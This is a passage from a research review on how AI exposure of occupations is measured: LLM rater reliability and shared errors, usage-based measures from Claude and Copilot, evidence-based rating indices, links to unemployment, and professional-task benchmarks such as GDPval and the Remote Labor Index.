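G is the true exposure of the task. The errors are b, which all raters share; δ, which is specific to one company's models or to one version; and u, which is specific to one rater's rating of one task. Averaging ratings does not reduce b. Averaging repeat runs of one model reduces only the chance part of u. Averaging different models reduces both u and δ, provided the panel includes models from different companies and generations.

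In the British study, about three-quarters of the variation in ratings came from differences between the task-occupation combinations, and the rest came from the raters. Of the raters' share, 72% was specific to one rater and one combination, 17% came from the model version and 11% from the company. So the nine models behaved more like nine separate raters than three company blocs, and averaging their ratings raised reliability from 0.75 for a single rating to 0.96 for all nine.

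That increase is roughly what the standard formula for averaged ratings predicts. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.75 and k = 9, this gives 6.75 / 7, or 0.96. Even if each rating had a reliability of only 0.5, the average of nine would have a reliability of 0.90.

A high reliability for an average therefore reflects the number of raters as much as their quality. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job adverts, reports reliabilities of 0.95 to 0.99 for the average of fourteen models. On the study's least reliable measure, a single model's reliability was only 0.57, but the formula still gives about 0.95 for the average of fourteen.

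Averaging also can't establish the right level, because the average depends on how many strict and generous raters the researcher happened to include. This is one reason to prefer ranks. Henseke and colleagues converted their scores to percentile ranks before using them.

Some uses depend on the level of the exposure scores, however. Ledingham and colleagues multiplied Civil Service salaries by average exposure to get a "technical opportunity" of about £7.5 billion a year, out of a salary bill of £21.1 billion. They don't present this as money the government would save. If every score were 0.1 lower, as they were with the older model versions, the figure would fall by about £2.1 billion.

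### Reporting a result under every rater

Averaging scores across models can hide that a conclusion depends on one or two of them. Yin and colleagues recommend reporting results from several models, and Henseke and colleagues did this by running each analysis nine times, once with each rater's scores.

Their result on pay held up, with a negative estimate under all nine raters. After 2022, pay in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure fell by about 2% relative to pay in one at the 25th percentile. The weakness is not the choice of rater but that the decline had started before ChatGPT came out, so the result isn't evidence that AI caused it.

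For new job adverts, the choice of rater mattered much more. In the first analysis, adverts fell after 2022 in more exposed occupations, whichever of the nine raters' scores were used. Henseke and colleagues then allowed jobs that people can do from home to follow their own trend, since remote work was changing over the same period. With this adjustment, the scores from seven raters gave a statistically significant positive effect, and those from the other two gave a small negative one. A researcher who used only one of those seven could have reported with apparent confidence that exposed occupations were gaining adverts.

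To summarise the nine estimates in one figure, Henseke and colleagues used a formula from the statistician Donald Rubin:

total variance = W + (1 + 1/9) × B

W is the average uncertainty from sampling, which any ordinary study reports, and B is the variance between the nine estimates. Disagreement between raters made up about 5% of the total for pay, 92% for the first analysis of adverts and 98% after the adjustment for remote work. These shares imply that a typical study with one rater would understate its margin of error by about 3% for pay, but for the adjusted advert result it would report a margin about a seventh of the right size. The large set of adverts had almost eliminated sampling error, which made the result look precise, but it had not reduced the rater's error.

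The nine models aren't a random sample of all possible raters, so even this wider margin covers only the disagreement among them. It doesn't cover errors that all nine make.

### Errors that all models share

If every model overrates AI's ability to solve problems at work by 0.2, the average rating will also be 0.2 too high. Results will look similar whichever model does the rating, and the models' agreement will look reassuring.

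Language models are likely to share some errors because they learn from overlapping collections of text. These probably include the research on AI exposure and much public discussion about which jobs AI will change, so the models' ratings may partly repeat those opinions. Newer models may also have been trained on text about how people use AI, so their ratings could reflect current use rather than a judgment of what AI could do. Yin and colleagues object more broadly that the method is circular, because the technology under study is used to measure its own reach, and adding more language models to the panel doesn't answer that objection.

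Comparing models' ratings with people's helps somewhat. In the Civil Service study, the average rating from the eight models correlated at 0.89 with the average from the fifteen human reviewers, better than any single model did. Ledingham and colleagues also repeatedly split the reviewers into groups of eight and seven. The models' average correlated with the average of the group of seven almost as well as the other eight reviewers' average did (0.87 compared with 0.89).

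This is good evidence that a panel of models can stand in for a panel of experts. But the experts worked with AI tools, followed the same rubric and scored tasks from only ten jobs, so they may have shared some of the models' mistaken ideas about AI, and their agreement with the models can't rule that out.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue in *Large Language Models* that researchers who use a model's labels in an estimate need trusted measurements for at least a sample of cases, so they can correct for the model's errors. Under the exposure rubric, raters judge whether AI would cut the time a task takes, so a trusted measurement would mean timing people as they do the task with and without AI, rather than collecting more opinions from raters.

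## Do the ratings match evidence and actual use?

Researchers check exposure ratings against existing evidence because timing people on about 19,000 O\*NET tasks, with and without AI, would cost far too much. They compare the ratings with records of AI use or with another group's classification of the same tasks. They also test whether a rating adds information beyond a simpler measure, and whether exposed workers later lost their jobs more often than others.

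### Records of AI use

In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how far people use its Claude models for the work of each occupation, which it calls "observed exposure". A program first assigns each conversation to the O\*NET task whose description is closest in meaning. To count, a task needs at least 100 work-related uses, and it also needs a label other than E0 in the 2023 ratings. *Who Counts as Exposed?* gives the formula for tasks that meet both conditions:

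score = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share of use

A task scores 0.5 if people only work on it together with Claude, and 1 if they always hand it over completely. All other tasks score zero. Anthropic then averages the scores for each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that Claude estimates take more of a worker's time.

Computer programmers score highest, at 75%. Computer and mathematical occupations as a group score 33%, although the 2023 ratings suggested that language models could help with 94% of their tasks. About 30% of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero.

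Microsoft researchers built another measure from roughly 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant in September 2024, according to Yin and Ogut. It scores each occupation from 0 to 1 on how applicable AI is to its work.

A score of zero doesn't show that AI can't do a task. For example, the 2023 ratings put authorising drug refills at E1, and Anthropic agreed that a language model could speed it up, but had never seen anyone use Claude for it. A task may score zero because the law requires a person to do it, or because the work happens inside software that Claude can't reach. People may also use another company's AI. Lawyers often rely on specialised legal services, and that use doesn't appear in Claude's records.

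The 2023 ratings broadly fit actual use. Tasks labeled E1 accounted for 68% of Claude use, while those labeled E0 accounted for only 3%, even though they make up about 44% of all tasks.

However, sorting conversations into tasks introduces errors because many conversations fit several occupations. Yin and Ogut cite research showing that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified under "Edit written materials or documents", a task found only in occupations that employ 1.6% of workers. Most of those conversations probably come from people in other jobs.

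A more serious problem is that Anthropic's measure depends on the ratings that researchers want to check. A task rated E0 scores zero however often people use Claude for it. The measure therefore can't show where the 2023 raters wrongly ruled a task out, and those mistakes are among the errors researchers would most like to find.

### Who uses each platform

Conversation records also reflect who uses a service. Yin and Ogut compared the occupations related to Claude conversations with those of US workers. The business column covers use through Anthropic's programming interface, which companies build into their own software.

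| Occupation group | Share of US workers | Share of consumer Claude use | Share of business Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Transportation and material moving | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

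Computer and mathematical work's share of consumer conversations is nine or ten times its share of employment, while for transportation the ratio is about a fiftieth. Collecting more conversations from the same users wouldn't correct this slant. The slant also changes over time. Between the December 2024 and February 2026 releases, 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut attribute this mainly to new products, such as a coding tool, that attracted different users.

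This evidence is indirect because Anthropic's records show the topic of a conversation, not the user's occupation. If a teacher asks Claude for help with a computer program, the conversation counts toward the total for computing. The difference between the consumer and business columns is more convincing because the same classifier sorted both.

Some occupations account for a larger share of AI conversations than of employment. Yin and Ogut corrected for this by dividing each occupation's exposure by the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of employment. The correction changed the most exposed occupations from statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. It also shrank the estimated effect of exposure on employment after 2022 by 93% for a score based on Claude and by 42% for one based on Copilot, whose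 users resemble the workforce more closely.

The correction multiplies an occupation's score by its share of employment, so large occupations rise partly because they are large, which may be why cashiers come near the top. The corrected Claude scores average 0.006 but reach 0.461, so a few big occupations probably influence the new estimate strongly. The 93% is good evidence that the original result was fragile, but the corrected ranking isn't obviously a better guide to which jobs AI could change.

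### Asking raters to use evidence

*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) argues that the problem starts earlier, when a language model rates a task from memory. Nobody can tell what such a rating is based on, and the model's training data may be out of date. The paper recommends that researchers base ratings on outside evidence, publish the reasoning for others to inspect, and redo the ratings regularly.

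To show that this is practical, they collected about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts. For each task, a search program found the most relevant passages and gave them to three open-weight models, along with survey data on the occupation's working conditions, such as how often people meet face to face. The models then labeled the task from E0 to E3, but with a 2026 AI agent as the reference system.

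The evidence made the ratings much more stable. Raising the randomness setting from its lowest value to 1 changed more than 20% of the labels without the evidence, but fewer than 1.6% with it. This gain in reliability would probably occur to some extent even if the passages were misleading, because every run would use the same ones.

Five people then compared the two labels in 200 cases where the evidence had changed the label, without knowing which one was based on evidence. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1% of cases and the other label in 24.3%. But the five were authors and members of their research group, and none took part as an expert on the jobs. Their agreement was also only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance. Mouchel and colleagues ran similar comparisons for a later index but declined to count the results as evidence, partly because their selection favoured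 cases in which their own label looked clearly better.

They also report that evidence raised the correlation between occupation scores and Claude use by 3.5% to 9.2%, depending on the model. They take this as a sign that models without evidence exaggerate what AI can do. That doesn't quite follow, because use of one company's AI is bound to be lower than what AI in general could do, so lower ratings will be closer to that use whether or not they are more accurate.

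Mouchel and colleagues use open models to do the rating, even if a closed model is stronger, because they argue that policymakers shouldn't depend on a system that nobody outside the company can audit. But their models are smaller than the systems they judge, and the researchers later acknowledged that this may make the ratings too cautious.

### Testing seven raters against Claude use

The same three researchers later released a larger index, described in *Who Counts as Exposed?* Seven open-weight models each rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O\*NET twice, once with context and once without. The context consisted of up to five retrieved passages, six facts about working conditions, and an instruction to split the task into steps and base the label on the steps that take most of the time.

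The researchers then combined the seven ratings in two ways. One was a plain average. The other, which they call calibration, used weights that brought the result as close as possible to Anthropic's measure of Claude use:

calibrated score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₇s₇

Here s₁ to s₇ are the seven models' scores for a task, and the weights w₁ to w₇ are non-negative and add up to 1. About 92% of tasks score zero on Anthropic's measure, so the best fit leans towards whichever model gives the lowest scores. With context, that model was Qwen3. It received 51% of the weight and two others received none, so calibration did more to select a low-scoring model than to combine the scores of all seven.

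The researchers compared the results with the 2023 scores using AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen task with recorded Claude use has a higher exposure score than a randomly chosen task without it, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The researchers tested the scores on 3,391 tasks held out of the calibration. Of these, 257 had recorded use. "Feasible" tasks are the 1,863 with 2023 scores above E0.

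| Scores | AUC, all tasks | AUC, feasible tasks | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 scores | 0.766 | 0.543 | 0.348 |
| No context, plain average | 0.813 | 0.653 | 0.465 |
| No context, calibrated | 0.821 | 0.670 | 0.377 |
| Context, plain average | 0.797 | 0.642 | 0.311 |
| Context, calibrated | 0.791 | 0.642 | 0.257 |

All four new versions did better than the 2023 scores, although the difference across all tasks was not quite statistically significant for the calibrated version with context.

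The 0.766 for the 2023 scores flatters them, because of the rule that E0 tasks can't count as used. Of the 3,134 test tasks without recorded use, 48.8% had an E0 label. The 2023 scores automatically win every comparison with one of those. In the remaining 51.2% they are right only 54.3% of the time:

0.488 × 1 + 0.512 × 0.543 = 0.766

Keeping the same E0 labels and scoring the remaining tasks at random would still have given 0.744. Almost all of the 2023 scores' performance on this test comes from separating E0 tasks from the others. Knowing whether a task was labelled E1 or E2 helps very little in predicting whether people use Claude for it.

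The new index leads partly because its scores are finer. The 2023 scores take only three values, so two E2 tasks always tie, whereas an average of seven ratings can usually separate them. When the researchers rounded the new scores to the same three values, the AUC for all tasks fell to between 0.748 and 0.788, which is not statistically different from the 2023 scores' 0.766. Among feasible tasks, the rounded scores still reached 0.598 to 0.639, clearly above the 2023 scores' 0.543, which is better evidence that the new ratings contain information the old ones lack.

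Adding context, the main remedy proposed in the earlier paper, did not improve the ranking of tasks. It lowered the AUC by 0.015 for the plain average and by 0.030 for the calibrated scores, and only the larger drop was statistically significant. Context mainly lowered the scores overall. With the plain average, the mean score fell by a third, from 0.465 to 0.311.

For whole occupations, context did bring the scores closer to Claude use. The correlation rose from 0.602 to 0.662 for the plain average and from 0.635 to 0.686 for the calibrated scores, compared with 0.640 for the 2023 scores. But all five sets of scores matched the order of occupations by use about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.688 and 0.702, so context improved the spacing between occupations rather than their order. The experiment also can't show whether the retrieved passages caused the improvement, because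 the models without context weren't told to find the slowest steps either.

### What the new ratings changed and missed

Some of the revisions are easy to believe. In 2023 GPT-4 labeled the flight attendant task of announcing delays E1, and the new index puts that task at E0. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Among tasks labeled E1 in 2023, people used Claude for 29.6% of those the calibrated index kept at E1, but only 8.6% of those it moved to E0.

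The index also misses some tasks that people use Claude for. Of the 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use, the calibrated version with context rates 304 (23.6%) as E0, and the plain average rates 12.3% as E0. One such task is critical care nurses documenting patients' medical histories. These ratings aren't all errors, because the rubric counts a task as exposed only if AI would halve the time it takes, and people may well use AI when it saves only a tenth of the time. So whether people use AI for a task doesn't establish whether the task is exposed.

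For a check that doesn't involve Anthropic, the researchers used a classification of tasks as physical or non-physical. The Microsoft team behind the Copilot measure had made it with GPT-5 and checked it against human judgments. The 2023 scores separated the two kinds of task with an AUC of 0.815, and the new versions reached 0.866 to 0.915. Rounding to three values lowered the calibrated version with context to 0.767, below the 2023 scores, while the other three new versions stayed above them.

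This is a fairly easy test. Under the 2026 rubric, raters must give E0 to any task that is more than half physical, so a high AUC mostly shows that the models followed the rubric. A rater could pass the test without knowing which office tasks AI can do.

### How much E2 should count

The 2023 scores and the new index differ most on tasks that AI could speed up only with added software or image capabilities. The 2023 scores put 41.4% of tasks in this group, while the seven models with context put 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven models rated more tasks as directly exposed than the 2023 scores did.

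The result therefore depends on the weight given to E2. Eloundou and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.5 in their beta score, and their alpha and zeta scores amount to weights of 0 and 1. *Who Counts as Exposed?* reports how many million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 under each weight. Both versions of the new index in this table use context.

| Weight on E2 | 2023 scores | New index, plain average | New index, calibrated |
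|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The calibrated index counts 17% fewer highly exposed workers than the 2023 scores with a weight of 0.5, but 56% more with a weight of 0. The 2023 count is much more sensitive to the weight, growing more than thirteenfold from the top to the bottom of the table, compared with about fivefold for the calibrated index.

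The researchers regard the weight as a choice about what an index is for, which no data can settle. This seems right for software that nobody has built, but three years after the 2023 ratings, one could at least check how much of the anticipated software now exists. Some E2 tasks have moved to E1 in the new index because an ordinary AI agent can now browse the web and use a spreadsheet.

Calibration changes which workers count as exposed, as well as how many. With E2 at half weight, the 2023 scores put 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers in highly exposed occupations, and the calibrated index puts 0.5% there. In the highest-paid fifth, the share rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. Fitting the index to Claude use builds in the slant towards well-paid office work that Yin and Ogut describe. The researchers therefore recommend the uncalibrated version for measuring what AI can do.

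### Comparison with simpler measures

An exposure score should add information beyond a plain description of the job. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, tested whether three well-known measures do so by comparing them with indices of how much cognitive and manual ability 773 occupations require.

| Measure | Correlation with cognitive ability | Correlation with manual ability |
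|---|---|---|
| Index by Felten and colleagues | 0.85 | −0.91 |
| 2023 GPT-4 scores | 0.70 | −0.83 |

Rai concludes that both measures are largely new labels for cognitive work. In the index by Felten and colleagues, a single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation across uses of AI, so an occupation that scores high for one use nearly always scores high for the others.

Both measures are also higher in better-paid occupations. But Rai found that among jobs with similar cognitive demands, the more exposed ones tended to pay less. A wage change in exposed occupations may therefore reflect a change in cognitive work generally, which could have many causes besides AI.

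Language models are tools for cognitive work, so a good measure of exposure to them should correlate with how cognitive a task is. *Who Counts as Exposed?* treats the separation of physical from non-physical tasks as a success, while Rai treats it as a warning sign. Both readings are reasonable, because a score has to make that separation, but a score that does little else adds little beyond identifying desk jobs. The AUC of 0.543 among feasible tasks suggests that the 2023 scores come close to this, at least as a guide to use.

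Webb's patent-based measure doesn't have the same problem. Its correlation with cognitive ability is 0.13, and its links with wages don't reverse. But it is almost unrelated to the other two AI measures, with correlations of 0.03 and −0.03. Random numbers wouldn't have the problem either, and Rai notes that this comparison has not yet shown that the patent measure captures exposure to AI.

### Later outcomes

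In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) checked exposure scores against records from state unemployment offices. For each US state and month from 2010 to 2020, they calculated the share of workers in each broad occupation group who were receiving unemployment benefits. They then tested how much of the variation in this "unemployment risk" each score explained.

Single scores explained little of the variation. The best, by Arntz and colleagues, explained 10.7%, and Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained 0.1%. A statistical model that combined all the scores explained 29.8%. Education, skills, state and time of year alone explained 57.4%, and adding the exposure scores raised this to 75.5%. Frank and colleagues conclude that the scores capture different aspects of exposure, and that relying on only one will give a distorted picture.

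The 18-point improvement is large, but it isn't good evidence about today's AI. The data end in 2020, before ChatGPT, and the combined model's two strongest predictors were its scores for computer use and industrial robots. The 2023 language-model scores had a small negative weight, meaning that unemployment risk was slightly lower in exposed occupations, other things being equal. The study also covers only about two dozen broad occupation groups, so a dozen scores can partly identify the individual groups and pick up differences in unemployment unrelated to technology.

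Anthropic compared its measure with official projections of job growth up to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower, while the 2023 scores alone showed no relationship. However, Anthropic notes that past projections have added little to a simple extension of earlier trends. The result also depends on which product's users are in the data. When Yin and Ogut replaced Anthropic's measure with one from Copilot, greater exposure still went with lower projected growth, but with ChatGPT data it went with higher projected growth.

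Anthropic also compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with no observed exposure. The gap has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Anthropic estimates that its method would detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it could easily have missed smaller effects. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, but this result was barely statistically significant.

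## How are models tested on the tasks themselves?

Giving a model the work and judging its output is a quicker and more direct way to find out what AI can do than studying employment records. TaxCalcBench did this for tax returns, where an answer key settles most disagreements about what is correct. Most office work, such as making a slide deck or writing a legal memo, has no answer key, so testers need professionals to write the tasks and usually to judge the results too.

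Most suites of this kind are built in similar steps. Researchers choose occupations, recruit people who have worked in them, and have them write requests like the ones they got at work, along with any files needed. A professional also produces the finished work, called the deliverable. Models then get the same request and files, and graders judge what they produce. This process excludes a lot of work. Researchers leave out physical jobs when they choose occupations, and they can't include tasks that depend on going back to a client with questions, because the written request has to contain everything.

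### What each grading rule rewards

In a blind comparison, a grader sees the model's deliverable and the professional's without knowing which is which, and picks the better one. With a checklist, the grader marks which requirements the work meets, and the score is usually the share met. Under an acceptance standard, the grader decides whether a client or manager would accept the work as it is.

Suppose a firm with five shops wants a memo on whether to close one. One model writes a polished memo that meets eight of ten checklist items but counts the rent twice, so it recommends closing a shop that makes money. Another model's memo looks plain and leaves out a chart and two minor comparisons, but its calculations and advice are right.

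| Grading rule | Handsome memo, wrong advice | Plain memo, right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist, share of items met | 80% | 70% |
| Checklist, every item required | Fails | Fails |
| Blind comparison with a good professional memo | Loses, if the grader checks the sums | Probably loses |
| Acceptance by the client | Fails, if the client checks the sums | Passes |

The checklist gives a higher score to the memo that would lose the firm a profitable shop. Giving the recommendation more weight would fix this case, but whoever writes a checklist has to guess in advance which mistakes will matter. The result of a blind comparison depends on what the memo is compared with, and either memo might beat one written by a careless professional. Acceptance is the measure closest to what an employer cares about, but it gives the least information, because a memo with one wrong number and a blank page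 both fail.

### GDPval: comparison with a professional

The best-known suite of professional work is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then picked the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. GPT-4o labeled every O\*NET task in an occupation as digital or not, and the occupation qualified if at least 60% of its work was digital. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

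The experts who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience, and fewer than one applicant in ten was chosen. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable based on the expert's own work. On average, five reviewers checked each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation. The median public task takes an expert about five hours, and the longest takes 100.

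The published results use only the 220 public tasks, so a score for a single occupation depends on five tasks. The 220 tasks involve 208 (14%) of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count for comparison.

Other experts in each occupation graded the work. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. A typical comparison took over an hour. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

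Claude Opus 4.1 did best in 2025, with work that beat or tied with the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did better on accuracy. OpenAI created the suite, so it is somewhat reassuring that a competitor's model ranked first.

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%, but that doesn't mean the other 61% of its work was useless. Patwardhan and colleagues had more experts look at the deliverables that had lost. About 29% of the new ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with 3% in the worse category. Another 23% preferred the model's version after all, and the remaining half or so called it usable but weaker than the professional's. If everything that won was also usable, GPT-5's score under an acceptance standard would have been roughly:

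0.39 + 0.61 × 0.71 = 0.82

The same deliverables could score 39% or about 82%, depending on whether they have to match an expert's work or only be good enough to use.

### What a win rate is worth in time

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model first, checking its work, and redoing the task from scratch if the work wasn't good enough:

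expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's working time, R is the time needed to review its work, w is its win rate and H is the time the expert would take alone. On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, so M was about 4.5 minutes. With 1 − w at 0.61, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as when working alone. GPT-4o, an older model with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down.

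With these review times, a model needs a win rate above about 28% to save any time. Even a model that always won would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because checking would still take 109 minutes. The formula may underestimate the time saved, since an expert would usually repair a decent draft instead of starting again. But it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses.

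### The automated grader

Expert grading is expensive, so OpenAI also trained a model to do the comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a verdict for the tested model as 1, a verdict for the professional as 0 and a tie as 0.5. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Agreement averaged 65.7% between the automated grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts.

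Two graders choosing at random would agree at least half the time, so the five-point gap is more significant than it looks, and even the experts' agreement is modest. Many of these disagreements cancel out in a model's total over 220 tasks, but a verdict on any one task is unreliable. The automated grader, which was based on GPT-5, also agreed less with people when it judged OpenAI's more capable models, which is worrying in a grader meant to track progress. It could not grade 12 of the 220 tasks.

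### GDPval since 2025

By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the top GDPval score, at 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Brand and Burnham (2026) compared three such suites in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and judged GDPval the closest to its ceiling.

Many newer scores come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which an AI judge compares models' deliverables. These comparisons produce an Elo rating, like those used in chess. Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 on the second version, over 100 points more than Claude Fable 5, according to the August 2026 newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. The comparisons include no human work, so the rating can't be converted into a win rate against professionals.

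Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task at its highest setting, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 took 60. A win rate doesn't show this difference, which could matter to a firm paying for the work.

Some of the tasks are also out of date. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% assume a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

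GDPval's requests spell out what the worker should do. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested versions cut to 42% of their original length, without hints such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on these because it struggled to work out the missing context. Working out what a client or manager wants is a large part of many jobs, so a high GDPval score is better evidence that AI can follow instructions than that it can take over a job.

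### Work that clients had already bought

The Remote Labor Index avoids a weakness of GDPval, whose tasks were written for a test. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the index from finished projects that they collected from freelancers on the website Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 240 of 550 projects passed review. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, and another wanted a minute-long animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The index leaves out work that needs conversation with a client, such as tutoring.

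Three graders compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's. The AI passes if its work satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it. This is stricter than acceptance alone, since work that a client might be happy with can still fail if the freelancer's was better.

Scale Labs reports that graders agreed 94.4% of the time. Chance could account for most of that agreement, as with the alpha scores in the 2023 exposure study, because two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

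When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. Scale Labs found amateurish quality in 45.6% of failed projects and incomplete work, such as a truncated video, in 35.7%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score in July 2026 was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. Its first published score was 16.1%. US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

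The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects improvements to the reference system as well as better models. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip if they needed one, and over 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each deliverable until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget per project was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. But Claude Opus 4.5 passed only about 4% even with more time and better software than the first agents had, so newer models probably account for much of the rise.

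The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human graders with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match the human graders' overall pass rate on older models, about 3%, then used it to grade two newer models.

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but gave the new ones scores two to three times too high. One of GPT-5.5's deliverables suggests why. The client had asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model and made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to notice this, and AI agents are still bad at that kind of computer work. A judge calibrated on one generation of models may fail on the next, because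 newer models make mistakes that are harder to see.

### Does success arrive suddenly?

GDPval's public set and the Remote Labor Index each have a few hundred tasks at most. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested models on 6,648 O\*NET tasks to find out how success spreads as models improve. In a "crashing wave", models quickly go from nearly always failing a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", they improve a little on almost every task. After a wave, an old score can be badly wrong for some tasks and still right for others, while a tide makes all the scores too low but leaves their order roughly intact.

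The researchers had GPT-4 pick out the O\*NET tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, which came to 62.6% of them. GPT-5 then turned each of these tasks into written cases of about 150 words that included all the necessary information. Each case went to five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, which answered in at most 700 words.

The graders, recruited online, were US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They confirmed that a case was realistic and typical of the task, then rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it, without being told that AI had written it. A 7 meant the work was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than that. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed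 attention checks, implausible answers and similar problems.

Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9. The workers also estimated how long each case would take a person, and the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T))

T is the human working time in minutes. The curve gives a success rate of 68% for a ten-minute task, 62% for a 100-minute task and 55% for a 1,000-minute task (about 17 hours). This decline is much gentler than the one on the software and research tasks of METR, a group that measures AI by human working time, where the slope is −1.08 instead of −0.27. If the success rate is 60% on tasks of one length, it would be 53% on tasks ten times as long with the slope of −0.27, and 34% with METR's.

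Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, as expected if AI progress is a rising tide. The best models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024, and on more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

Success also varied by field, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The repair figure covers only the parts of those jobs that someone can do in writing.

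### How far to trust the gentle slope

The 700-word limit on answers may have flattened the curve. A job that takes a worker a week usually produces more text than that, so some graders may have approved an outline of the work. Mertens and colleagues reply that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit rarely constrained them, and that a limit that hurt long tasks would have made the curve steeper. The second point holds if graders penalised thin answers to long tasks, but they may have judged them only as answers to a short written case.

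Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the curve. The researchers calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap with METR, which seems too large an error. Inconsistent grading is another possible cause. The 12,078 cases had five answers each and received 60,845 ratings in total, so most answers got only one rating, and the experts in GDPval often disagreed.

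Other test suites give mixed support for the idea that longer tasks are harder for models. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index, which uses full-sized projects with no word limit, doesn't fall as projects get longer. But in GDPval, models did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. The link between length and difficulty probably depends on the kind of work. Current models still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled musician, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

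The slope also affects how fast progress looks. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. Their curve is nearly flat, so a small rise in success rate corresponds to a large increase in task length. The same improvement on a curve as steep as METR's would give a doubling time of about 11 months. The researchers therefore prefer to report the change in success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

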